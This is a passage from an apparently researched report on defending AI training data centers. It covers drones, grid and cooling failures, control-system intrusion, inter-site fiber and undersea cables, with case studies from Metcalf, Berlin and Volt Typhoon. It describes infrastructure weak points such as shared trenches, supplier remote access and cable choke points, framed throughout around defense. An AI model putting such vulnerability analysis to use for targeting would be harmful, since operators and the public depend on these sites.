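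Some newer drones emit no control signal, as Stokel-Walker points out. They can follow a route stored in memory, for example, or take commands through a thin optical fiber. Radio receivers can't detect these drones, and there is no radio link to jam. A site that expects state attackers therefore needs radar to detect drones, cameras to confirm what the radar has found, and some physical means of stopping them. Radio receivers are still worth having against hobbyists and less capable attackers, and they may help police find the pilot.

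False alarms matter as much as missed drones. Americans had registered more than a million drones by December 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), and most flights are legal. The more harmless flights a site detects, the more time its guards spend checking them. This lengthens T<sub>assess</sub>, the part of the timing rule that a drone defense has the least room to extend.

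### Who may jam or shoot down a drone

In the United States, a data center's own guards generally may not shoot down or jam a drone. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down may be a crime. Jamming may violate laws on communications and satellites, and hacking a drone's controls may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Even listening to its control signals can raise problems under wiretap laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes these obstacles for the police, who needed an exemption from Congress. The Justice and Homeland Security departments got one in 2018, and state and local police got theirs in December 2025 through the SAFER SKIES Act, which covers threats to critical infrastructure.

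Police forces can use the new power only under strict conditions, which took effect in July 2026. Officers must complete a two-week course at an FBI center in Alabama before they can disable drones, and contractors cannot be certified. By July 1 the center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) call the single training site an unnecessary bottleneck. Officers certified through a separate online course may detect and track drones but may not disable them, even in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

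Police must complete most of the paperwork before an attack, including giving the FBI 30 days' notice of any operation that may involve disabling drones. The Congressional Research Service explains that critical infrastructure sites can get a standing plan lasting up to 365 days, so a permanent police team could be ready when a drone appears. The officers would still have to judge that the threat was credible and keep their response proportionate. They have up to five minutes after switching on their equipment to notify air traffic control, so the call need not delay their response. Their authority to disable drones expires at the end of 2031, according to an order from the FCC, the US communications regulator.

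In practice, a drone over a private American cluster can be stopped within a minute or two only if certified police or federal officers are already there with their equipment. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in April 2026 would let trained owners and operators of high-risk sites use approved countermeasures themselves. According to Venable, the bill names nuclear plants, key substations and grid control centers, and would leave the secretary of homeland security to decide whether to include data centers.

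France has already gone further with a law, passed in August 2026, that allows approved operators of critical infrastructure and their contractors to detect, jam and shoot down drones near designated sites. Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* reports that the government wants to equip its most important sites by 2027 and that a test program had cataloged 17 counter-drone systems by October. Rules elsewhere in Europe vary widely, and in some cases it is unclear who may order a response. A data center company with sites in several EU countries therefore can't assume that the same drone defenses are lawful at all of them.

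British law has traditionally reserved powers to act against drones for the state. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes deliberate interference with radio signals an offence, and the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 gave the police, but not site owners, the power to order a drone to land.

### Private air defense or the state's

The main argument for private defense is that the state can't post a team at every large data center, and a defender who isn't already there will arrive too late. The operator also knows which flights to expect and would lose the most in an attack.

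The case against it is that mistakes can harm other people. Jamming can disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). A downed drone may land on a road or a house, and Reuters found that liability for such accidents was still a problem for companies in Europe. Training doesn't remove the risk. In February 2026, US military personnel in Texas shot down a US border agency drone, according to AVweb. Shooting a drone down over the data center may not protect it much, since the wreckage and any unexploded warhead could still land on the roof.

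Under present law, a permanent team of certified officers, equipped and trained at the company's expense, seems the better arrangement for the few largest American sites. The officers would be close enough to respond in time, and the decision to use force would stay with someone who answers to the public. The obvious drawback is unfairness, because a small police department might end up guarding one wealthy company. If Congress does extend the power to operators, it could begin with systems that catch drones in nets, which endanger aircraft less than jamming does.

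Cost figures suggest that money is a smaller obstacle than the law. The FAA estimates that its proposed zones would cost $21 million to $31 million a year for more than 9,000 sites, or at most about $3,400 per site, but that pays for little more than applications, compliance and government review. American Security Project estimates that US AI data centers need at least $2 billion in additional cyber and physical defenses by 2030, which is small compared with the tens of billions that a single large campus can cost. Public money has so far gone mainly to protecting crowds. SecurityInfoWatch's *Safer Skies Act paves the way for drone defense in the US* describes $500 million in federal funds for counter-drone work around the 2026 World Cup.

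Only armed forces have the radar coverage and interceptors to stop missiles and large military drones, and even they let some through. An Associated Press analysis cited by Newsweek found that more than 115 drone and missile strikes claimed by Iran or its allies had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites with US equipment by the end of August. The count excludes attacks that defenders stopped, so it can't be used to calculate how often defenses failed. Many of those sites were military bases, and a data center is unlikely to be better protected. One within range of such weapons still needs fire compartments and closable air intakes, however good its air defense.

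## Power, cooling and building control systems

Damage many kilometers away can cut a data center's power. Much of the equipment that supplies it belongs to a utility, and the lines often cross unguarded land and water. On site, training depends on transformers, batteries, pumps and coolers, and on the industrial computers that control them. A failure in any of these systems can stop a training run even if the accelerators are undamaged.

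### From the substation to the rack

Electricity usually reaches a large campus at 100 kilovolts or more. Transformers at the substation and beside each building lower the voltage in stages, and power supplies in the racks convert alternating current to direct current for the chips.

Batteries take over within milliseconds of a grid failure and last for minutes, while generators usually start within a minute. Some operators don't buy generators for the whole training load, because a run can resume from a checkpoint. The batteries then only have to keep the machines on long enough to save their work and shut down cleanly.

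The table gives typical ranges for large sites. The replacement times assume that the operator has to buy new equipment.

| What fails | What takes over | For how long | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | Batteries, then generators | Minutes, then one to three days on stored fuel | Days for a temporary line, months for a permanent one |
| Large transformer | Other transformers at the substation | Indefinitely, if they have spare capacity | Two to four years |
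| Main switchboard | A second power path | Indefinitely | Six months to more than a year |
| Generator | A spare generator | As long as the fuel lasts | One to two years or more |
| Coolant pump | A standby pump | Indefinitely | Days to weeks |
| Chiller or cooling tower | A spare unit, sometimes a tank of cold water | Indefinitely with a spare, minutes with a tank | Several months to a year |

The long waits are partly due to the building boom. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the US consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) write that many critical data center components are on multi-year back order. They also expect deliveries from China to slow as Chinese AI projects compete for the same parts.

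Fuel delivery is a major constraint on running a large site on diesel generators. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a 150 MW site like Meta's would need about 900,000 liters a day. That would take 30 tanker trucks carrying 30,000 liters each, or one every 48 minutes, and an emergency may have closed the roads they need.

### From the chip to outside air

In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant flows through a metal plate on each accelerator and carries the heat to a heat exchanger. A second loop of water takes it from there to chillers or cooling towers, which release it outdoors. The heat that the water removes is:

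Q = ṁ × c × ΔT

Here ṁ is the mass of water flowing per second, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (about 4.19 kilojoules) and ΔT is the rise in the water's temperature. A hall that uses 7.5 MW, about as much as one of Meta's, needs roughly 180 liters of water per second if the water warms by 10°C.

If the coolant stops flowing, the small amount of liquid next to each chip heats up within seconds, and the accelerators slow down or switch off. A tank holding 250 cubic meters of cold water could absorb the hall's full heat output for about 23 minutes, but only if the pumps still have power. If batteries supplied the computers but not the pumps, the chips would keep producing heat with nothing to carry it away.

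### Why backups fail together

Engineers plan backup for equipment that breaks at random. Suppose a site has two power feeds, each out of service 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are out together only 0.01 percent of the time:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that one in ten of those failures has a cause common to both feeds, such as a shared trench or a shared controller. The chance that both are out becomes:

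0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

That is about 11 times as high, although neither feed has become less reliable. Adding a third feed along the same trench would barely help, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all the risk.

The original figures are almost no use for estimating the risk from an attacker. Someone who wants to stop the site will attack both feeds, and if each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success, both will fail 64 percent of the time. Identical controllers have the same weakness, since one software flaw could disable two cooling systems from the same manufacturer, even though they may never break down on the same day by chance.

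### The Metcalf substation, 2013

On April 16, 2013, gunfire damaged the Metcalf substation near San Jose, which helps supply Silicon Valley. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Incident Investigation Report* (2013) lists gunshot damage to 10 of 11 transformers in the 500-kilovolt yard and three of four transformer banks in the 230-kilovolt yard. It puts the cost at $15.4 million. Press accounts, including the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on electric grid raises alarm* (2014), report 17 damaged transformers.

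No customer lost power. Smith (2014) reported in the Wall Street Journal that grid operators routed electricity around the substation and asked local power plants to produce more. Repairs took 27 days. According to the same account, the shooters left a minute before a police car arrived, so the response was too slow even with an alarm from the fence. Someone had also cut six fiber-optic lines nearby about half an hour before the break-in, so such a site needs a second path for alarms and emergency calls, such as radio.

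The utility at first played the attack down as vandalism. Jon Wellinghoff, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator, later called it terrorism and argued that slightly different circumstances could have made it disastrous.

### The Berlin cable fire, 2026

An attack in Berlin destroyed much cheaper equipment but caused a far worse outage. Early on January 3, 2026, arsonists burned the cables on a bridge over the Teltow Canal, near the Lichterfelde power station, cutting power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in freezing weather. Reconnecting everyone took about 100 hours, according to *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026), an account by the grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin.

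Berlin's economy senator, Franziska Giffey, told a committee of the state parliament that the bridge carried five high-voltage lines and ten medium-voltage cables. They failed one after another over 42 minutes. According to the transcript of the meeting (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2026), the lines supplied six substations. Two of these failed, and the other four kept running, partly because they had other connections.

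Berlin plans its grid by the n-1 rule, under which the network must survive the loss of any one important line or component without overloading the rest. The city government acknowledged in its answer to a legislator's question (Ahmadi, *Härtung der kritischen Infrastruktur*, 2026) that the rule does not require lines to follow separate routes. A grid can therefore comply and still have several lines on one bridge. *Resilienz in Berlin*, an expert commission's report on the blackout (Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues), found that the operator's work to separate the cables on one such bridge was half finished when the fire started.

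Engineers could not begin repairs until mid-morning, when the police released the crime scene. They then found that the heat had fused the cables into a lump, so they laid a temporary line. The operator expected to restore the original connection by the end of 2026 and planned to keep adding cables in the district until 2030.

A training campus might wait longer for power than Berlin's households did. A temporary line that can supply a few districts may be too small for a load of several hundred megawatts, and a utility would presumably reconnect homes and hospitals first. In Berlin, engineers rerouted power to two hospitals by the first evening.

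Some backups also didn't work as people expected during the blackout. DCNews' *Grupul Vulcan*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, describes a hospital where the generator started but the heating failed because the gas supply pumps were outside the grounds and not connected to the generator. At another clinic, 1,800 liters of diesel lasted only about 20 hours. About 95 percent of the city's solar installations produced nothing because they could not run without the grid. A data center can have any of these problems, and the surest way to find them is to disconnect the site from the grid and run it on its own equipment for longer than a routine generator test.

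Broemme and colleagues want everyone with a role in a Berlin emergency to be able, by 2029, to keep core functions going for ten days. A 150 MW cluster running at full load would need 9 million liters of diesel to last that long. It makes more sense for a training site to plan for a long shutdown, with enough fuel to keep the control systems, security, fire protection and storage running.

### What the Berlin attackers said they wanted

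A group calling itself Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed the attack in a statement that police considered credible. The group was protesting against fossil fuels and the growing power demand of AI data centers, according to CBS News' *Berlin mayor calls left-wing arson attack behind massive power outage terrorism*. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* quotes the group complaining about "energy-guzzling" technologies.

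The statement is not entirely consistent. It contains both a boast about cutting off the "ruling class" in wealthy districts and a claim that outages "were not the goal" (Tanno, Shukla and Kappeler, *Thousands of Berliners lost power for days after climate activists struck*, CNN, 2026). AI was one grievance among several, and the power station and cables served the city in general. The Berlin case is therefore a poor example of an attack on AI, but it shows that hostility to data centers can put the shared grid at risk.

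Federal prosecutors took over the investigation, and the suspected offenses include membership in a terrorist organization, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nach Angriff auf Stromnetz*. In July the tabloid Berliner Kurier reported that investigators had apparently identified suspects (Mandurino 2026, *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*). Until a court hears the case, the only account of the motive is the group's own.

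The fire was one of a series. In September 2025, an arson attack cut power to about 50,000 customers in the Köpenick district for some 60 hours (Volksstimme, *Ermittlungen zu Stromausfall noch bei Polizei*). In October 2026, a fire on a cable bridge in Marzahn, in eastern Berlin, cut power to 19 businesses until generators arrived that morning. *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller, 2026) reports that a previously unknown group claimed the attack and named three companies it had targeted because their products also have military uses.

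Marzahn is the closest of these cases to what a data center might face. Whoever set the fire apparently chose the cable because of the companies it supplied, and accepted that those companies' neighbors would lose power too.

### How attackers reach the control systems

Attackers can also stop a pump or open a circuit breaker through the computers that operate it. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) control most of this equipment. These small industrial computers repeatedly read a sensor, compare the reading with a target, and adjust a valve, pump or fan. Supervisory software collects readings from many PLCs, displays them to staff and sends new targets.

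An intruder who took over the building control software could shut down the cooling in every hall at once and falsify readings to hide the damage. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while the operators' screens showed normal values.

An intruder can reach the control systems through a supplier or through the office network. Manufacturers of chillers, generators and battery systems often keep a remote connection to the equipment they maintain, so a password stolen from one supplier may give access to many customers' sites. Staff use the office network to read energy data and to reach the control systems from their desks, so an intruder who gets into an employee's email account may be able to reach those systems too.

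Equipment may also be compromised before it is delivered. Harris and Harris warn that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage, and they regard PLCs as an underrated risk. The dependence on Chinese parts is easier to establish than any tampering with them. Harris and Harris state as fact that back-door electronics have been found in Chinese-made transformers, but they cite only a news story, which is thin support for such a serious claim.

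According to a former intelligence official, the only guaranteed defense against compromised equipment is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the parts. No data center company could do that on a commercial schedule. It is more practical to assume that some controller will eventually turn out to be compromised and to limit what it can do.

### Volt Typhoon in utility networks

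The clearest public warning that a state is preparing such attacks concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese government. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and several partners published a joint advisory. They had confirmed that the group broke into organizations in communications, energy, transport and water, and found that it had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

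The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to move from office networks into OT and disrupt services during a crisis or war. The advisory lists tampering with heating and air conditioning in server rooms among the possible effects. The intruders are hard to tell from ordinary staff because they mostly used stolen accounts and the administration tools already on the victims' machines.

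The evidence for the break-ins is stronger than the evidence for their purpose. The agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's intentions partly from its choice of victims, many of which had little worth spying on, and China denies involvement. The advisory does not report that the group has cut anyone's power. Still, a data center operator cannot remove an intruder from its utility's network, so it has to plan for a grid failure that comes without warning and at the worst time.

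### Limiting what a hostile controller can do

Segmentation divides the control network into zones and blocks most traffic between them. If each hall has its own cooling controllers and passwords, an intruder in one hall can't simply move on to the next. This also restores some of the independence that halls lose when they share a controller. Suppliers can still get access for repairs, but only when staff open the connection for a particular job and monitor the work.

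A one-way gateway is stricter because its hardware can send data in only one direction, typically with a light source on one side of a fiber and only a receiver on the other. Temperature and power readings can leave the control network, but no command can come back through the gateway. This also means nobody can fix a fault remotely, and the gateway won't stop an insider or a technician with an infected laptop who is already on the protected side.

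Manual controls let staff run the equipment without the software. In December 2015, hackers who had entered through the office networks of three Ukrainian power companies opened breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A data center can recover this way only if its pumps and switches have manual controls and enough people on each shift have practiced with them.

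Hard-wired limits work without software. A temperature switch can cut power to a rack, and a relief valve can open when pressure gets too high, regardless of the controller's commands. These limits protect the hardware, but an attacker can still stop the training run by pushing the system past one of them.

Independent sensors help staff notice false readings. The accelerators measure their own temperatures, so operators can compare those with the cooling system's readings. They can also compare the power a hall uses with the heat its cooling water removes. If the hall's electricity meters show 7.5 MW but the cooling controller reports 180 liters of water per second warming by only 5°C, the water would be carrying away just 3.8 MW. Either a sensor is wrong or the heat is going somewhere else, and both warrant an immediate check. The comparison is of little use if all the readings pass through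 the same controller.

### Gladstone AI's $20,000 attack

Gladstone AI's best-known claim is that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The claim combines two people's estimates. A special forces operator told Harris and Harris that a strike on a key component could cost "under 20k", provided the attackers had the necessary parts. They then asked the site's security lead how long repairs would take, and he answered, "A year? Six months at least."

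The published account reports no test of the attack and redacts the method, so outsiders cannot check whether it would work. It is also unclear whether the quoted cost includes reconnaissance, labor and failed attempts. Comparing that cost with the site's $2 billion price exaggerates the loss, because most of the money bought equipment that would survive. If the site loses its value evenly over five years, six to twelve months of idleness would waste $200 million to $400 million, which is still at least 10,000 times the supposed cost of the attack.

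The public record offers better evidence that attacks are cheap than that they cause long outages. At Metcalf, attackers with rifles caused $15.4 million of damage, but repairs took 27 days and no customer lost power. Berlin's outage lasted about four days. Amazon's Gulf sites were out of service for more than six months after Iran attacked them with drones that outside analysts often estimate cost $20,000 to $50,000 each. But Iran was at war and kept attacking Bahrain during the repairs.

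Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a TIME article on the report, adds that Harris and Harris heard of a real attack on one component of a similar site that would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded. The article names neither the site nor the component, so this account can't be verified either. Harris and Harris also concede that "simple and cheap add-ons" could block the cheapest versions of their attack, so the claim may no longer hold for a site that has installed them since the November 2024 visit.

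An operator can test the idea on its own site without knowing the redacted method. For each component whose loss would stop the cluster, the outage lasts as long as the fastest available remedy:

T<sub>outage</sub> = min(T<sub>bypass</sub>, T<sub>spare</sub>, T<sub>new</sub>)

The length of an outage depends on how quickly the operator can route around the damaged component, install a spare or buy a new one. Customers in Berlin waited about four days because the bypass took about 100 hours, although the permanent replacement took about a year. Gladstone AI's figure is plausible for a component that has no bypass or spare and takes six months or more to buy. An operator that finds such a component in its drawings should protect it first, regardless of what an attack would cost.

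## Data links inside, between and beyond the sites

A training cluster depends on three kinds of data link. Short cables join the accelerators inside it, dedicated fiber joins sites that train one model together, and long-distance cables on land and under the sea connect a site to the rest of the world. An attacker can cut a link, tap it to read the traffic, or alter the traffic in transit.

| Link | Effect of a cut | Effect of a tap | Effect of altered traffic |
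|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a cluster | Some racks drop out, and a synchronous run may have to restart | Gradients or weights leak | False gradients reach every copy of the model |
| Between sites training one model | Training slows, or stops if there is no other route | Gradients or weights leak without anyone entering a site | False gradients reach every copy without anyone entering a site |
| Long-distance and submarine | Training usually continues, but backups, new data and remote access suffer | Data, code or checkpoints leak | Corrupted data or software may reach the cluster |

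Links inside a cluster are the hardest to reach and the easiest to repair. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's Fairwater data centers, where NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, joins up to 72 GPUs in a rack and Ethernet joins the racks. The network spreads packets over many paths and quickly resends lost ones, so one cut cable should do little harm. An insider could do more damage by sending a bad configuration to all the switches at once, which would disable the spare paths too.

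### How much a cut slows training

Suppose two sites train a model with one trillion parameters, and each number in the gradient takes up 2 bytes. After every step, each site sends the other:

10<sup>12</sup> × 2 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 16 terabits

Ten equal fibers with a combined capacity of 10 terabits per second (Tbit/s) can complete a 16-terabit exchange in 1.6 seconds. If an attacker cuts nine of them, the exchange takes 16 seconds. Distance adds much less delay, because light takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of fiber.

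Suppose each step also needs 20 seconds of computing, and the sites can't compute while they exchange gradients. Losing nine fibers lengthens each step from 21.6 to 36 seconds, so the run progresses at 60 percent of its former speed. If the tenth fiber is lost too, the run stops at the end of the current step.

The ten fibers protect the run only if they follow different routes, since an excavator that hits a cable usually cuts every fiber in it. Modern equipment makes it tempting to use even fewer fibers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes that one pair can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or about 51 Tbit/s. At that capacity, one pair could handle all the traffic in the example.

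Sites can also exchange updates less often. Synchronizing every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the average load from roughly 0.8 Tbit/s to 1.6 Gbit/s. Each exchange still involves 16 terabits, so the peak load stays the same unless the sites spread the transfer out. But with one fiber left, the run would lose only 16 seconds in every 10,000. A complete cut might not delay the run at all if crews repaired it before the next exchange, which could be up to 2.8 hours away.

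### Training across several sites

Companies already train models across buildings and cities. Google split Gemini 2.5's training among several nearby data center buildings, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the connection uses dedicated fiber, some of it new and some bought years earlier. A Microsoft executive quoted in *multicluster training*, an online collection of notes, says the company's AI network can carry up to 400 terabits, presumably per second. Microsoft also uses the network to assign different jobs to different sites, so the connection alone doesn't prove that a single training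 run spans both.

Epoch AI has designed a much larger hypothetical network, in which 4,800 km of fiber joins 23 sites for a 10-gigawatt training run. Neighboring sites exchange data at 6,000 Tbit/s, and each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI concludes that the design is feasible, but expects companies to prefer single campuses if they can get enough power, partly because every link adds a point of failure.

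With the run spread over 23 sites, a missile that destroyed one of them would leave most of the computing capacity intact. But nobody can fence 4,800 km of fiber, and cutting it takes far less skill than hitting a building with a missile. If the sites form a ring, traffic can go the long way around after one cut, probably more slowly, but a second cut elsewhere splits the ring in two.

### Low-communication methods

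Most recent methods for synchronizing less often build on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each of M sites trains its own copy of the model for H steps. It then compares its parameters θ with those it had at the last exchange, and the sites average the differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>new</sub>)

An optimizer uses this average to update the shared model, and every site starts the next H steps from the result.

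*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of these methods, gives an example of how synchronizing less often helps GPUs connected by slow internet links. The GPUs spend 6.25 percent of their time computing if they synchronize after every step, and more than 97 percent if they synchronize every 500 steps. These figures are consistent with 4 seconds to compute each step and 60 seconds for each synchronization.

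DiLoCo needs less bandwidth, but a broken link can still delay every site. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) notes that the slowest link limits the speed of the exchange and that one failed link can abort it entirely. It lets the copies of the model differ slightly instead of making them identical each time. In *NoLoCo*, Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues (2025) have sites exchange updates in small groups, so no exchange needs every site. The models they tested, with up to 6.8 billion parameters, trained as well as with DiLoCo or slightly faster.

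*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in letting one site fail without stopping the others. Each group of accelerators, called a learner, trains at its own pace and sends pieces of its model to a central program, the syncer. The syncer combines what it receives and gives any missing learner a weight of zero. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the current state from another learner and resumes training.

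In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, one failed every 26 seconds. A training run split among eight learners still did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a conventional run that could drop its failed machines. The two approaches produced models of about the same quality.

The simulation covered only random failures, but a saboteur would probably target the syncer, because every learner sends its updates to it. An operator expecting sabotage would want a standby syncer at another site, reachable by another route.

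The real tests are also small. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, while the trillion-parameter model in the example above is about 83 times as large. The links between the regions ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s. At those speeds, one full exchange of 2-byte gradients would take 38 to 96 seconds, so the chips would have been idle for much of a conventional training run.

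Results also vary between versions of the method. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that cut communication up to 500-fold for models of up to 10 billion parameters. Douillard and colleagues point out that the paper's own version did worse than standard training.

*AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the interval between exchanges during the run, and its models ended with a slightly lower training error than DiLoCo's. A similar mechanism might let an operator lengthen the interval after a link is cut instead of stopping the run. An operator should test this before relying on it for a frontier model, for instance by disconnecting a site on purpose and checking whether the model still learns as well.

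### Separate routes and early warning

The most reliable protection against a cut is a second route that shares no trench, bridge, tunnel or building with the first. Buying capacity from two telecom companies doesn't guarantee this, since both may rent space in the same duct. An operator needs maps of the physical routes and a contract that forbids the supplier from changing the routes without notice. Each route also needs spare capacity. If two routes normally carry 5 Tbit/s each and have no room for more, losing one doubles the time the exchange takes in the example, from 1.6 to 3.2 seconds.

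Most of the cost of an underground fiber route is digging. Epoch AI estimates that installation costs about $53,000 per kilometer, and a cable with 120 fiber pairs costs $6,700 per kilometer. At those rates, a second 1,000 km route would cost about $60 million, a tiny fraction of the price of a large site.

The fiber itself can also detect an approaching threat. In distributed acoustic sensing, a device at one end sends laser pulses down the fiber, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter a little of the light back. Vibrations from an excavator or a dragging anchor stretch the glass slightly and change the returning light. The time t that the light takes to return gives the distance d to the disturbance:

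d = v × t / 2

Here v is the speed of light in the fiber, about 200,000 km per second. Light that returns after 400 microseconds comes from 40 km away. One device typically covers up to about 100 km, so a long land route needs several. Amplifiers in undersea cables usually block the returning light, so the method works mostly on the stretches near shore.

An excavator may take several minutes to dig down to a cable, which is long enough to phone the construction company but probably not to drive there. Road traffic and farm work cause false alarms, and a determined attacker might finish before anyone arrived. Even then, the repair crew would know from the sensor where to go. On land, crews can often splice a cable within a day if the police let them reach it.

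### Encryption and the SL5 rules

Encryption scrambles traffic with a secret key, so someone who taps the fiber can't read it. This is important for links between sites. In Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, the syncer sends out every piece of the updated model over 24 steps. An eavesdropper on one unencrypted link could collect the whole model in that time.

Encryption alone doesn't protect packets from alteration, so the sender must also authenticate them. The sender uses the key to compute a short tag from each packet, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If someone has changed even one bit, the tags won't match and the receiver discards the packet. An ordinary checksum wouldn't help, because an attacker could compute a new one for the altered packet. Numbering the packets lets the receiver reject an old one that someone has recorded and sent again.

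Neither measure helps if someone cuts the fiber. Both protect traffic only between the two encryption devices, so if an insider corrupts a gradient before it reaches the first device, that device will still give it a valid tag. An attacker who alters every packet can also stop the run, because the receiver will discard them all, though this is much better for the operator than a silently corrupted model.

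The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has unusually strict rules for links between sites. It requires at least two encryption devices in series on each link, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Each device must meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic equipment. Using two devices makes the link slightly less reliable, since traffic stops if either fails. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, the link works about 99.8 percent of the time. A second route therefore needs its own pair of devices.

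The rules are even stricter for weight enclaves, the isolated networks that hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave must stay within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. The standard limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and data too large to send at that rate must travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives carried by a guarded courier. Cables that carry traffic out of the secure area, for instance to another building, must be physically protected even when the traffic is encrypted.

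This conflicts with multi-site training. The gradients in the example are the same size as the model's weights at the same precision, so a link that can exchange the gradients in 1.6 seconds could be used to steal the model just as quickly. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules. As a speculative alternative, they suggest exchanging gradients once a day on physical media during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. At 20 seconds per step, the sites would train separately for 4,320 steps between exchanges, almost nine times DiLoCo's 500.

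The draft leaves open whether even several good encryption devices can secure a long link against a state. The uncertainty is mainly about theft and tampering, so a company that cares more about keeping a run going might reasonably accept encrypted fiber. A company protecting a model that a rival state badly wants might instead keep the whole run on one campus and accept the greater physical risk.

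### Accidents and sabotage at sea

Large training runs rarely send gradients over submarine cables, so cutting a cable will seldom stop a run. But a cut can isolate a site from its owner, especially in a small country with few cables. The cluster can keep training on data it already holds, while the owner struggles to supervise it or copy its checkpoints elsewhere. A trillion-parameter checkpoint with its optimizer state might be 14 terabytes, which would take about three hours to send over a 10 Gbit/s backup link.

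Undersea cables suffer 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide, mostly from accidents (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026, *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?*). Fishing gear and anchors are common causes. Sabotage can be hard to tell from an accident (Business Standard, *An oceanic task*). A cable's operator can detect a break and arrange a repair, but has no power to investigate a suspicious ship. Recent cases range from accidents to sabotage that led to convictions.

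| Place and date | Damage | What investigators or officials concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Matsu Islands, Taiwan, February 2023 | Two cables | Taiwan blamed Chinese ships but did not establish intent |
| Red Sea, February 2024 | Three cables | Probably the anchor of a ship that a Houthi missile had disabled |
| Latvia–Sweden, January 2025 | One cable | Swedish prosecutors ruled out sabotage |
| Taiwan–Penghu, February 2025 | One cable | A Taiwanese court convicted a Chinese captain of deliberate damage |
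| Red Sea near Jeddah, September 2025 | Two cables | Cause not established |
| Finland–Estonia, verdict in 2026 | Two cables | A Finnish court convicted two crew members of sabotage |
| Syria–Egypt, reported in 2026 | One cable | Syria's state operator claimed sabotage |

The Finnish court sentenced a Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and an Azerbaijani crew member to two years and ten months, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. An earlier Finnish case, over the tanker Eagle S, failed in 2025 because the court found it had no jurisdiction. The Syrian case, reported in Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*, is much weaker evidence because it relies on a claim by the company that lost the service.

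The 2024 damage to Red Sea cables doesn't fit neatly into either category. The Houthis attacked a ship on purpose, but its dragging anchor probably hit the cables by chance. UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables* identifies the ship as the Rubymar. Repairs took months, according to Gândul's *Iranul vrea să atace cablurile de internet subacvatice și centrele de date*. War can therefore cut cables and delay their repair even when nobody targets them.

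### Iran's threat to the Gulf cables

In October 2026 Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that cables, data centers and AI facilities in the region could come under attack if war with the United States resumed. Two senior Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Tehran had detailed plans to hit undersea cables in the Gulf, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*. One of them added that Iran would try to prevent repairs. A Revolutionary Guards official spoke of seven major cables under the Strait of Hormuz, but the research firm TeleGeography counts six.

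That month three tankers under US sanctions and an Iranian fishing boat slowed, circled or lingered above cables in the Gulf of Oman. UA.News' *Windward tracked Iran-linked tankers near subsea cables* reports that Windward, a maritime intelligence company, thinks the vessels might have been mapping the cable routes or placing explosives while their tracking signals were off. Windward's ship tracks and satellite images justify suspicion and closer surveillance, but do not show that anyone touched a cable.

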